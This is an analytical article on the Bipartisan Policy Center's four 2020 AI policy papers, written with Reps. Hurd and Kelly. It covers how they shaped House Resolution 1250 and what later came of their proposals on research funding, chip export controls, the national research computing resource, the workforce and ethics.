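# The Bipartisan Policy Center's AI policy work and its push for a US national AI strategy, 2020 to 2024

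## How the project began and how the papers were made

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a non-profit think tank in Washington that looks for policies both major US parties can support. In 2019 and 2020 it worked with Representatives Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, on a national strategy for artificial intelligence. The work led to four papers, on the workforce, national security, research and development, and ethics. The papers became the basis of H.Res. 1250, a non-binding resolution that the House of Representatives adopted on 8 December 2020.

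BPC began its technology policy work with this project in late 2019, according to its *AI Accountability Policy RFC* (2023), a comment letter to the US Department of Commerce. The two representatives had started earlier. Hurd, a former undercover CIA officer, chaired the House subcommittee on information technology in 2018. Kelly was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, and later said that AI had not been a high priority for her before she took that post.

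### The 2018 hearings

In February 2018 the subcommittee opened *Game Changers*, a House Oversight Committee series of three hearings. Four witnesses from companies and universities testified at the first, on 14 February. The second, on 7 March, covered the federal government's own use of AI. The last, on 18 April, covered what government should do about problems such as bias, privacy and global competitiveness.

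Hurd and Kelly released *Rise of the Machines* on 25 September 2018 (House Oversight Committee, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) discussed lost jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Its chief recommendation was more federal money for research, after witnesses had warned that US funding was flat while other governments were raising theirs. Hurd and Kelly were cautious about regulation. They said agencies should first ask whether existing rules already cover a risk, and that a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new rules. They also held that the United States could not keep its lead without political leadership from Congress as well as the president, and this became the premise of the later project.

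The Senate held a hearing on AI more than a year before the early 2018 hearing that Kelly (2020), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, said she and Hurd had held as the first in Congress. She was speaking on the House floor on the day the resolution passed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) announced a subcommittee hearing for 30 November 2016, chaired by Senator Ted Cruz. The Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* described it as the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI, and the five witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Hurd and Kelly's own 2018 report also counted six AI hearings to date, two of them in the Senate in 2016 and 2017. By their count, the February 2018 hearing was the first in the House, which may be what Kelly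 meant.

### What a national strategy meant in 2020

A national AI strategy sets a country's priorities for AI across government, including research funding, training and security. By 2020 the United States had several such documents, all from the executive branch. The Obama administration published a research and development plan in 2016, and the Trump administration updated it in 2019. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. In January 2020 his administration released draft guidance on how agencies should regulate AI.

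Views differed on whether the executive order amounted to a national AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), by BPC and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted more than 19 countries with national AI strategies or plans, but listed only the executive order for the United States. White House official Lynne Parker presented the order as the administration's strategy for American leadership, according to *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019), a summary by SIFMA, a financial industry association.

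Congress, however, had no plan of its own. An executive order can direct agencies, but only Congress can appropriate money, and the next president can revoke the order. Members were writing AI bills and amendments one at a time. National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee had advanced two major AI bills the day before BPC's first paper came out, and that several more AI amendments were in the House version of the annual defence bill. BPC's *AI and the Workforce* (2020) accordingly had a modest stated goal, which was to give the legislative branch possible actions that would build on the work of both administrations.

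### From the announcement to the four papers

Hurd announced the collaboration at an event in October 2019. BPC's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative* listed four areas of work: US leadership in research and adoption, regulation that would promote fairness and privacy without stifling innovation, a skilled workforce, and norms to protect national and economic security. The eventual papers covered similar subjects, and the work on regulation became the paper on ethics. BPC also promised an expert advisory group with members from business, universities, consumer advocacy, civil rights and national security. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the partners planned to assemble the experts over the next few months before writing a framework.

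The consultation took most of a year and closed with an online event on 25 August 2020, transcribed in BPC's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020). BPC's president, Jason Grumet, said there that BPC had heard from more than 80 organisations and individuals at about half a dozen meetings. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist at the Brookings Institution, had moderated an early session with Hurd and Kelly on bias. She recalled that the ethics group had argued over whose principles should define fairness, and over whether Congress should look at an AI system's inputs or its outputs. The participants did agree that a framework should start from ethical principles and minimise discrimination.

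BPC then wrote the national security paper with CSET and the research and development paper with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. It named no co-author for the other two. BPC said it wrote all four "in consultation with" Hurd and Kelly and thanked them for guidance throughout the drafting, but they were not formally authors.

| Paper | Release in 2020 | Co-author with BPC |
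|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 23 July | None |
| National security | 30 July | CSET |
| Research and development | 6 August | CNAS |
| Ethics | 25 August | None |

BPC and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* came out after the workforce paper, whose release National Journal covered on 23 July. Hurd said at the August event that this order was deliberate, since AI would affect workers in every industry. The words "June 2020" on BPC's web page for the national security paper therefore cannot be its release date. They interrupt a sentence about the 2018 report and are missing from the same sentence in CSET's copy, so they are probably a date line from the printed layout that slipped into the text. They may record when the authors finished a draft.

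The third date comes from i360Gov's *Report Recommends Doubling Federal Funding for AI Research*, a digest of a news story from Friday 7 August, which put the announcement on Thursday. The last paper is the easiest to date because BPC's *New BPC Report Explores AI & Ethics* announced it on the day of the online event.

### Who took part and who paid

BPC's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* names 86 people outside its staff who informed the papers or commented on them. Nine came from CSET, more than from any other organisation. Google and IBM had four each, and NVIDIA, Accenture and Visa also appear. The list includes government officials from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the intelligence research agency IARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. BPC also consulted likely critics: Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties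 Union (ACLU), three people from the National Fair Housing Alliance, and three from the AI Now Institute at New York University, among them Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the large technology companies.

Apart from Hurd's own office, every senator's or representative's office on BPC's list belonged to a Democrat. This may be weak evidence of who was consulted, because the list seems incomplete. A BPC spokesman told National Journal that officials from the White House science office, then under a Republican president, had joined parts of the process, but the list includes no one from that office.

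Nine companies paid for the work: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. Several sell AI products or services, and some sell to the government, so they had a direct interest in federal AI policy. Thirteen of the contributors worked for seven of these companies. None worked for Cotiviti, a health care analytics company, but its chief executive, Emad Rizk, had spoken on a panel at BPC's AI event in October 2019. Three worked for Workday, which makes human resources software, and one of them, Chandler Morse, moderated the expert panel at the August event. Grumet introduced Morse as one of the anchors of the process and did not mention that Workday was a funder.

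BPC said that inclusion on the list "does not indicate an endorsement of the papers' findings." This matters most for groups such as the ACLU and AI Now, whose names might otherwise suggest that civil liberties advocates had approved the result. It also limits what anyone can infer about the companies. The names and funding are good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence. BPC published neither the drafts nor the comments it received, so nobody can tell which passages, if any, a funder or critic changed. A company may also have paid for the project because it already liked BPC's direction.

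BPC and CNAS's *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership* cites an earlier CNAS report, *The American AI Century*, as one of the works it aimed to advance. It also calls on Congress to adopt recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence.

### The overlap with NSCAI

NSCAI's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the opening talk at BPC's August event. He urged Congress and the executive branch to adopt BPC's recommendations quickly, and remarked on how similar they were to his own commission's. Both bodies had divided the subject into national security, workforce and research. Schmidt said this showed "either common wisdom or common delusion", and hoped it was the former.

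He also offered a simpler explanation, which was that two of his commissioners, Jason Matheny and Robert Work, had ties to CSET and CNAS, the two think tanks that had helped BPC write its papers. The record of a House Budget Committee hearing two weeks later, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce* (2020), lists Matheny as CSET's founding director and an NSCAI commissioner. BPC also lists him as a contributor. Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, had once been chief executive of CNAS, as a speaker mentioned when introducing him at a CNAS (2020) event.

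Schmidt told the audience that the group of people having this conversation was "too small", and asked more of its members to join organisations like these. Press coverage of the first paper supports his point. National Journal quoted two outside experts on the need for a strategy, Martijn Rasser of CNAS and Tim Hwang of CSET. Both worked for BPC's partners, and Rasser had contributed to the papers.

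None of this is improper, and in 2020 few people in Washington knew both the technology and the policy. But when BPC's papers endorse NSCAI's recommendations and NSCAI's chairman then endorses BPC's papers, the two endorsements are not independent. The ethics paper is somewhat different because it had no think tank co-author, and Schmidt, who spoke on the day it came out, mentioned having seen only the other three.

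### Why a resolution

Hurd and Kelly wanted to put the papers' main points before the House as a resolution. The House can adopt a simple resolution (H.Res.) alone, but a concurrent resolution (H.Con.Res.) also needs the Senate's agreement. Neither has the force of law. The usual wording, "sense of the House", means that the House is stating an opinion.

At the August event Hurd gave a practical reason for choosing a resolution, despite its weakness. He said an AI bill would have to pass through several committees, each guarding its jurisdiction. A resolution could set a broad direction, and members could turn single recommendations into bills later, in that Congress or a future one. Hurd then invited any congressional staff who were watching to sign their bosses up as co-sponsors. Grumet replied that BPC is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of charity whose lobbying US tax law restricts.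 A partner organisation, BPC Action, did some of the promotion instead. Its *1 Pager on National AI Strategy Resolution* (2020) said the text would come in September and would build on BPC's meetings.

The two representatives used both forms. They introduced a concurrent resolution, H.Con.Res. 116, in September 2020, and the House adopted the simple resolution, H.Res. 1250, in December. Hurd had little time for the second step, the bills, because he was retiring from Congress at the end of the year. National Journal had warned in July that the recommendations would be harder to get through the committees without him.

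## What the four papers recommended

Hurd hoped that members of Congress would turn individual recommendations into bills. The workforce, national security and research papers alone contain 64 numbered recommendations. Many would have required only a study or a review, but a few would have cost billions of dollars or changed US trade policy. Some appear more than once. In BPC and CSET's national security paper, recommendations 13 and 15 are both to adopt NSCAI's proposals on working with allies. Number 15 follows a sentence about dealing with China and Russia, where it makes little sense, so it may have replaced another recommendation by mistake.

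### National security: where the military should use AI

BPC and CSET wanted the US military to use more AI, but to start with logistics, maintenance and office work because of technical weaknesses in machine learning. Most modern AI relies on machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. BPC and CSET called such systems brittle, because they can fail in unexpected ways on unfamiliar inputs, and opaque, because even experts struggle to understand how they process information. Both faults were worst in deep learning, one of the most promising and widely used types of machine learning.

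These faults matter more in war than in most civilian work. An enemy can look for inputs that make a system fail, and combat produces situations that the training data did not cover. BPC and CSET listed friendly fire and unintended escalation among the possible results.

BPC and CSET borrowed a scale from RAND, a research institute, which had sorted military AI by how much harm a failure could do and how unpredictable the surroundings are. The scale runs from "enterprise AI" at the safe end, through "mission support AI", to "operational AI" at the dangerous end. BPC and CSET judged machine learning unfit for operational uses and for many mission support uses. They therefore advised defence and intelligence agencies, in recommendation 21, to concentrate on uses that are not safety-critical until the technology became much more reliable, secure and interpretable.

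That line is hard to draw. BPC and CSET praised Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software helped analysts find hostile activity in drone video during the campaign against Islamic State. A mistake by the software could contribute to a wrong strike, even with an analyst watching the video. BPC and CSET did not say whether recommendation 21 would have allowed Maven, and they set no test for when a system was reliable enough.

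Part of the difficulty, according to BPC and CSET, was that testers had no agreed best practice for such a test and were making do with informal methods. Before the Pentagon fields a system, it conducts testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), and its established methods rely on exhaustive checks in advance. Those methods suit software built on written rules, because testers can check that the program follows the rules. A machine learning system instead consists of numerical functions learned from data, and it can produce too many different outputs for anyone to test them all. BPC and CSET pointed to an approach from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which developers keep checking a system as they build and change it.

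Recommendation 22 would have given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the resources to lead federal work on testing machine learning. Recommendation 23 would have funded basic research on such testing through the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Both were necessary for recommendation 21 to be a temporary limit, because without better tests agencies could never show that a system was ready for more dangerous work.

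Better tests would not settle how far soldiers should trust a system that passes them. BPC and CSET reported conflicting evidence on whether people trust machines too little or too much, and called for research on trust under stress. Schmidt said at BPC's August event that US doctrine keeps a human in the loop, but that an operator with only seconds to act is unlikely to question the accuracy of an AI system's instruction to press the button.

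Waiting to field military AI is also risky, because a rival may field it first. BPC and CSET acknowledged that China and Russia were eager to do so, and warned that the pressure to keep up could cause accidents. They still held that leading in responsible use was the best course. They did not estimate how much of its military advantage the United States might lose by being careful.

### Measuring rivals and talking to them

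The urgency of the race depended on who was ahead, and BPC and CSET thought the usual comparisons between countries were too vague. They described two kinds of comparison. A capabilities-based comparison covers what a country has or produces, such as research funding, papers, patents and chip factories. A conditions-based comparison covers what allows it to keep producing them, including its schools, supply of skilled people, access to labelled data and links with foreign researchers. In Recommendation 18, BPC and CSET asked the intelligence agencies to use both.

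Chips are a good example of the difference. By 2020 China could make fairly advanced chips, which would count as a capability. But its factories depended on imported machines, so counting only the factories would have overstated China's position. BPC and CSET based their case for export controls on this dependence.

Recommendations 16 and 17 were meant to lower the risk that military AI would cause an unintended conflict. Recommendation 16 called for talks on AI safety with Chinese and Russian experts, partly to clarify each side's military doctrine. These would be "track 2" talks, among people outside government, or "track 1.5" talks, which officials also attend. Recommendation 17 was for the State Department and US allies to explore crisis communication with both countries, so that an accident involving an AI system would be less likely to escalate.

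At BPC's August event, Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, who helped draft the paper, compared this with the Cold War. She mentioned the "red phones" connecting US and Soviet leaders, and said the United States had shared technology with the Soviets to prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons. She added that US-Soviet relations were much more hostile then than US-China relations were in 2020.

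The comparison is good evidence that enemies can cooperate on safety. It is less useful for deciding what they would share, because a lock on a nuclear weapon is a known device, whereas BPC and CSET had just argued that nobody knew how to make machine learning reliable. They also did not discuss whether China would want to talk about safety while the United States was trying to hold back the Chinese chip industry.

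### The case for controlling chip equipment

The paper's most detailed argument was about computer chips. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) had explained that governments would look to hardware because AI software, data and algorithms are poor targets for export controls. BPC and CSET added that a state-of-the-art AI chip could be more than 10,000 times faster and more efficient than an older general-purpose chip. A country without such chips could not realistically build the most advanced systems.

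Only a few firms, in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, could make the best chips. Recommendation 24 was for the US government to coordinate with South Korea and Taiwan to keep advanced AI chips from the Chinese and Russian militaries. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on its own chip factories but could not build the specialised equipment they needed. Most of that equipment came from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so these three countries could slow China down if they acted together, which was the aim of recommendation 25.

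BPC and CSET wanted officials to refuse licences to export advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, to China unless there was a special reason to approve them. This policy is called presumptive denial. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller and more efficient transistors. In 2020 the export control threshold for lithography machines was 45 nanometres, both in the US control list and in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of arms and of goods with military uses. But officials judged licence applications case by case and approved most of them, and China had reached 14 nanometres. BPC and CSET proposed keeping the threshold but switching to presumptive denial, which would limit China to making 65-nanometre chips, the generation before 45.

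BPC and CSET estimated that training and running AI systems on 65-nanometre chips would cost 25 times as much as on 5-nanometre chips, the most advanced at the time. Much of the difference comes from electricity, because older chips have larger, slower transistors that use more power. CSET calculated that using older AI chips raised overall costs at least tenfold.

However, the estimate assumes that China would have to use the chips it made itself. This conflicts with BPC and CSET's argument that equipment makers would not necessarily lose revenue, because chip production would move to other countries, whose factories would buy the machines and sell the chips to Chinese customers. A Chinese company that could buy 5-nanometre chips from Taiwan would not pay 25 times as much for its computing. Only buyers cut off from foreign chips would pay that, and recommendation 24 covered only military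 buyers. Other buyers would mainly have become dependent on foreign suppliers, and the United States and its allies might later have used that dependence as leverage.

The revenue claim is also weak because some of China's demand for equipment came from its government's drive for self-sufficiency, and factories elsewhere would not necessarily have replaced those orders. It holds only if every leading supplier country takes part and Chinese firms fail to make substitutes.

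Later events tested part of BPC and CSET's proposal for joint export controls. The United States announced broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Japan and the Netherlands announced equipment controls only in May and June 2023, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the think tank IAPS. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* found that Chinese chipmakers were replacing US equipment with Chinese and third-country machines, which diverted revenue from US companies. It attributed this to unusually broad controls that the United States had imposed alone. This is strong evidence against acting alone, but weaker evidence against joint controls.

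Another CSIS analysis, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, compared chip equipment with electric cars, where Chinese suppliers grew quickly by working with Tesla. It attributed the difference mainly to how hard chip equipment is to make, and much less to export controls. If so, US toolmakers might have lost some Chinese customers even without the controls. The controls did more for BPC and CSET's main aim. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concluded that they had significantly set back China's AI chip making.

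### Research: $25 billion a year

In the research paper, BPC and CNAS asked Congress to raise federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2020, they put unclassified defence spending on AI research at about $4 billion and the White House's request for other AI research at nearly $1 billion. The target was about five times that combined total and would have required spending to grow by about 38% a year for five years.

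They also endorsed a much smaller step, an immediate doubling, which i360Gov put in its headline. NSCAI's proposal applied only to research outside the Defense Department, so it would have added $1 billion of the $20 billion increase.

The larger figure came from CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), which used the same two baselines. CNAS called the target realistic because it was less than 19% of all the unclassified research funding the president had requested for fiscal 2020. Neither CNAS nor BPC worked out which projects would need $25 billion. CNAS compared the target with the Manhattan Project, which cost $23 billion over five years in 2018 dollars, less than AI research would have received in a single year. CNAS had also advised raising the money in phases, to give agencies time to plan. The 2020 paper repeated the target and the deadline almost eight months later but left out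 this advice.

A viewer at BPC's August event asked where the money would come from during the pandemic. Rasser conceded there would be trade-offs, but said the economy still depended on technologies the government had funded decades earlier, such as the internet and GPS. BPC and CNAS asked Congress to raise total federal research spending from about 0.7% of GDP in 2018 to 1.2%, rather than fund AI at the expense of other fields.

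A second proposal was a publicly funded national pool of computing power and data for researchers. University researchers increasingly lacked the computing power and large data sets that machine learning needs. In March 2020, Stanford University's Human-Centered AI Institute and 22 university presidents and provosts had called for a task force to set up a "National Research Cloud". BPC and CNAS asked Congress to convene that task force or a similar one. They pointed to the supercomputers that government, companies and universities had just pooled for COVID-19 research as evidence that sharing on this scale was possible. They also wanted funding for AI methods that need less data and computing power.

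### Workforce: specialists and everyone else

In the workforce paper, BPC described a shortage of AI specialists. The share of new computer science PhDs who chose industry over universities had risen from 38% to 57% in about a decade, which made it harder to find people to teach the next generation. More than half of the country's AI workers came from abroad. BPC did not formally define AI talent or estimate how many more specialists were needed, so these figures are better evidence of competition for specialists than of the size of any shortage.

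BPC also called for a bipartisan approach to recruiting foreign talent, but none of its 25 recommendations deals with visas. In 2019, CNAS had proposed raising the cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers and removing it for people with advanced degrees. BPC did not explain why it left visas out, but the parties' disagreement over immigration may be the reason.

Much of BPC's answer was shorter training. "Last-mile" courses teach the skills an employer needs in less time than a degree takes, but many were expensive and lacked accreditation. BPC wanted to let students use Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income college students, for high-quality job training. It asked Congress to make this change in the July 2020 PDF of its paper, but asked only for a pilot programme in the version on its website. BPC also wanted federal agencies to check that their hiring rules did not shut out people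 who had AI skills but a less traditional background. At the August event, Hurd also questioned whether every such job needs a four-year degree.

For the wider workforce, BPC relied on estimates of how many tasks machines could take over. The Brookings Institution had calculated that about 36 million US jobs, a quarter of the total, would have high exposure by 2030, meaning that machines could do at least 70% of their tasks. Another 52 million would have medium exposure and 57 million low exposure. The World Economic Forum put the potential for automation at 35% to 50% in manufacturing, transport and retail by 2035. The McKinsey Global Institute put it at 30% to 40% for jobs with many repetitive tasks.

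These numbers cover different groups of workers, so they cannot be averaged, and they are not forecasts of job losses. BPC noted that the number of bank tellers had grown after cash machines took over part of their work, and conceded that researchers disagreed about both the scale and the speed of the change. It expected tasks that require creativity and problem-solving to be safer, a forecast that has held up poorly since chatbots that write and program came into wide use.

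BPC's advice did not depend on any one estimate. BPC asked officials to keep assessing which jobs AI was changing, and asked Congress to create Lifelong Learning Accounts, which would be savings accounts for training, funded by both workers and employers.

### Ethics: voluntary standards or mandatory ones

The last paper, BPC's *AI and Ethics* (2020), dealt with bias, fairness and privacy. One of its examples was a hospital system that diagnoses patients and suggests what resources each should receive. Such a system might save lives, but it might also learn biases from its training data and harm the patients who are already most vulnerable. BPC wanted more research on such problems and a more diverse AI workforce. It also proposed regulation that built on existing rules where possible and varied with how AI was used.

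At BPC's August event, Hurd explained the reliance on existing law. A bank teller may not discriminate when issuing a home loan, so an algorithm may not either. Hurd thought expertise was missing, and that the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the congressional committees that oversee it needed to understand AI well enough to notice when someone used it to discriminate.

The approach was also risk-based, with stricter rules for uses that can do more harm. Turner Lee said at the same event that she did not want the government to legislate which films a service recommends to her, but that credit, employment and health care might need federal rules.

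BPC treated privacy as a related but separate problem. It supported a federal privacy law and wanted Congress to consider AI when writing it. It also wanted NIST to develop voluntary standards on bias and fairness, which would give companies common terms and best practices.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, agreed with BPC about the privacy law but not about the standards. In *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020), EPIC called BPC's standards "optional" and said that it recommends "baseline mandatory technical standards for AI". EPIC did not argue the point there, but one reason for mandatory standards is that a company can ignore a voluntary standard its system would fail.

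BPC gave its reasons most fully in its 2021 comments to NIST, which was preparing a voluntary framework for AI risk. The comments repeated much of the four papers. BPC had found no agreement on what fairness, bias or privacy mean. Many mathematical measures of fairness are mutually exclusive, so two people can examine the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Even the right measure of accuracy depends on how a system is used. A system that looks for cancer in scans can raise false alarms, which lead to needless procedures, or miss tumours, which delays treatment. Its designers have to decide which error is worse. BPC concluded that such choices require detailed knowledge of each sector. *Advancing AI*, BPC's summary of its views from earlier that year, had also backed White House guidance meant to keep regulation from impeding innovation.

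These are good reasons not to write one definition of fairness into law, but they are weaker reasons to reject other mandatory minimums. Congress could, for example, require companies to test high-risk systems for bias and publish the results, without specifying which measure of fairness the systems must meet. Discrimination law helps only if someone detects the discrimination, and an applicant may never learn that an algorithm was behind a refusal. Testing could therefore be useful even though, as BPC could reply, that law already binds every lender and employer.

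## What the House adopted and what became of the proposals

Hurd introduced the concurrent resolution, H.Con.Res. 116, on 16 September 2020 with 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans. The House referred it to six committees, and ProPublica's bill tracker entry, *H.CON.RES.116* (2020), lists no action after that day. On 4 December Hurd introduced a revised text as a simple resolution, H.Res. 1250, with eight cosponsors, four from each party. The House adopted it on 8 December.

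The change of form meant the Senate no longer had to agree. That probably mattered, because this Congress had only a month left and Hurd was leaving when it ended.

### Hurd's case for a resolution

Hurd wanted to avoid disputes between committees. He also said at BPC's August event that Congress needed to assert its own role in setting priorities, and that future Congresses could use the framework whoever won the November election. He compared the framework to the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had published cyber defence recommendations for members of Congress to turn into legislation.

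In late September he was still "twisting arms" for more cosponsors, according to FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020). He wanted to turn "80-plus recommendations" into separate bills, each as narrow as possible so that it would pass more easily. He wanted every congressional committee to have its own oversight plan, rather than creating a "Department of AI".

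Hurd also hoped for a scorecard like the one Congress uses to grade agencies under a 2014 law on federal IT purchasing. He doubted that scorecard at first but came to think it had changed how agencies behaved. The IT law gives agencies duties that an auditor can grade, but H.Res. 1250 would be harder to grade because it has no deadlines or spending figures and gives few tasks to a named agency.

### How it passed

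The House referred H.Res. 1250 to the same six committees as the September measure, as ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020) shows. On 8 December Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to remove the resolution from all six and consider it immediately. The Congressional Record (2020) records no objection, and the House adopted the resolution without a recorded vote.

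A single objection would have stopped Tonko's request, and the Speaker normally allows such requests only after leaders of both parties have cleared them. Kelly's short speech celebrating the resolution's passage appears about a hundred pages before the adoption in that day's record, so the leaders had evidently settled the matter beforehand. This is good evidence that neither party's leaders minded the text, but it doesn't show much about how many members actively supported it.

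EdWeek Market Brief's *House Passes Artificial Intelligence National Strategy That Includes Education To-Do List* called H.Res. 1250 "somewhat of a baby step". The resolution orders no action, unlike the bill the House passed immediately before it, which ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support research on manipulated media. *US HR1250* (2020), on the tracker LegiScan, labels the resolution "died in chamber", although the House adopted it and a simple resolution needs no further step.

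### Five principles and 48 recommendations

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1250* (2020) lists five principles to guide a national strategy: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research and development, and "ethics, reduced bias, fairness, and privacy". Four of them correspond to BPC's papers. The section on the fifth, global leadership, is one sentence long and has no supporting detail. The other sections each present findings, followed by "matters to consider".

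MeriTalk reported that the resolution contained 78 actions, but counting each separate item in the text as one recommendation gives 48, with one on leadership, 14 on the workforce and 11 in each of the other three sections. Grumet gave a similar count, 50 recommendations and 20 principles from BPC's papers, in a statement that Donnellan published as *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership*. MeriTalk's figure may describe the papers instead, since three of them alone contain 64 numbered recommendations.

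Some of the resolution's findings came almost word for word from the think tanks. In December 2019, CNAS wrote that joint work with foreign researchers can bring "great benefit and little detriment" to the United States. BPC and CNAS repeated the sentence in their 2020 paper, and the House adopted it as a finding, adding a condition about proper safeguards. The shared wording is direct evidence of BPC's influence on the resolution.

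### What the House kept and what it dropped

The September wording of H.Con.Res. 116 is available in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guiding Principles of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the United States* (2020), a draft dated 3 September. The version Hurd introduced on 16 September may differ in places.

| Proposal | BPC's papers | September draft | December text |
|---|---|---|---|
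| Federal AI research spending | $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025 | Increase, no figure | Increase, no figure |
| Chip equipment for China | Presumptive denial of licences | Not included | Not included |
| AI safety talks with China and Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National computing and data resource | Convene a task force to establish it | Consider establishing it | Consider establishing it |
| Pell Grants for job training | Yes | Pilot programme | Not included |
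| Fellowships to bring AI experts into government | Yes | Yes | Not included |
| Federal privacy law | Yes | Enact legislation | "Advance" reforms |

The most expensive and most specific proposals disappeared before September. Hurd and Kelly kept a finding that export controls on chips and chip equipment would be important. But under the heading "Export and investment controls", they recommended only that the United States work with allies to prevent the misuse of AI by China, Russia and other adversaries, without mentioning controls or chips.

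Between September and December, the number of recommendations fell from 54 to 48. All of the net loss was in the workforce section, which went from 21 to 14. Besides the Pell Grant pilot and the fellowships, the House dropped proposed studies on making education more affordable and teaching computer science earlier. It also removed a reference to "last-mile" training, and replaced a call for the government to "implement policies" to include under-represented students with a statement that their inclusion would benefit the workforce.

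The House made a smaller change on privacy. EPIC's *Reps. Hurd, Kelly Introduce Resolution to Guide U.S. AI Policy* (2020) listed enacting federal privacy legislation first among the September recommendations. In December, the House asked committees to "advance Federal privacy reforms", which could mean much less than passing a law. But it added one recommendation to the ethics section, that agencies develop policies to identify the data used to train and run their AI systems.

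The national security recommendations hardly changed after September, possibly because the six committees included Education and Labor but not Armed Services. Committee staff often ask for edits before they release a measure, and the cuts to education and training look like such edits, though no public record confirms that they were. If they were, the committees influenced the measure even though Hurd avoided committee votes.

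The national security paper by BPC and CSET included "interpretability" among the standards that machine learning should meet before agencies used it in safety-critical settings. Both resolutions changed the word to "interoperability", possibly by mistake. Interpretability means that people can understand how a system reaches its results, while interoperability means that different systems can work together. A targeting system could exchange data with allied equipment even if its operators did not know why it chose a target. The House also weakened the recommendation by asking agencies only to "prioritize" AI for non-critical tasks.

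### The computing resource

Kelly credited the resolution to the 2018 hearings and more than a year's work with BPC. No known official record credits BPC or the resolution for what later happened to the computing resource, chip controls, research spending or limits on military AI.

In June 2020, members of both chambers introduced a bill for a task force to plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Stanford had already called for a shared research cloud, and BPC and CNAS published their paper two months after the bill was introduced. Congress put the task force into the National AI Initiative Act, part of the annual defence act. The House approved the final version of the defence act on 8 December 2020, the same day it adopted H.Res. 1250, and the defence act became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto.

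The House adopted the resolution, which said Congress "should consider establishing" a computing resource, on the same day it voted to start planning one, so the resolution cannot have produced the task force. BPC and CNAS's paper came out early enough to have helped keep the proposal in the defence act, but it was not the origin of the idea.

Others then developed the plan. Stanford HAI's *Building National AI Research Resource* (2021) set out a blueprint, which was discussed at a feedback session in August 2021. Its acknowledgements include House and Senate staff and Dewey Murdick of CSET. NSCAI also backed the resource in its final report that year. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024, with computing power and other help from federal agencies and technology companies.

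In 2025 the NSF began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. The CREATE AI Act, a separate bill to establish the NAIRR in law, had not passed by the start of 2026. On 14 January 2026 a House subcommittee heard from the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says the hearing would inform work on reauthorising the National AI Initiative Act. More than five years after the papers, researchers had a working pilot, but not the large, permanent resource the task force had planned.

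### Controls on chips and chip equipment

CNAS had already proposed multilateral controls on chip equipment in December 2019, naming Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands as other leading suppliers. CSET separately advised the next administration to work with allies to control both the equipment and the military use of AI chips. NSCAI's 2021 final report recommended a presumption of denial for export licenses for advanced lithography machines, in coordination with Japan and the Netherlands. Because these proposals overlap so much, it is impossible to tell from the later rules whose advice, if anyone's, persuaded officials.

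The US rules of October 2022 used presumptive denial, but more narrowly than BPC and CSET had proposed. The Commerce Department applied it to equipment for Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, the kind that do calculations, the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres. BPC and CSET had wanted to enforce the existing 45-nanometre threshold, which would have affected far more of China's chip industry.

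On finished chips, the government went further than BPC and CSET. Their paper covered only military buyers, but the 2022 rules also restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to civilian buyers in China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips abroad, which made the paper's estimate that older chips would raise computing costs 25-fold more relevant. The estimate was still inaccurate, because China could already make chips much more advanced than 65 nanometres.

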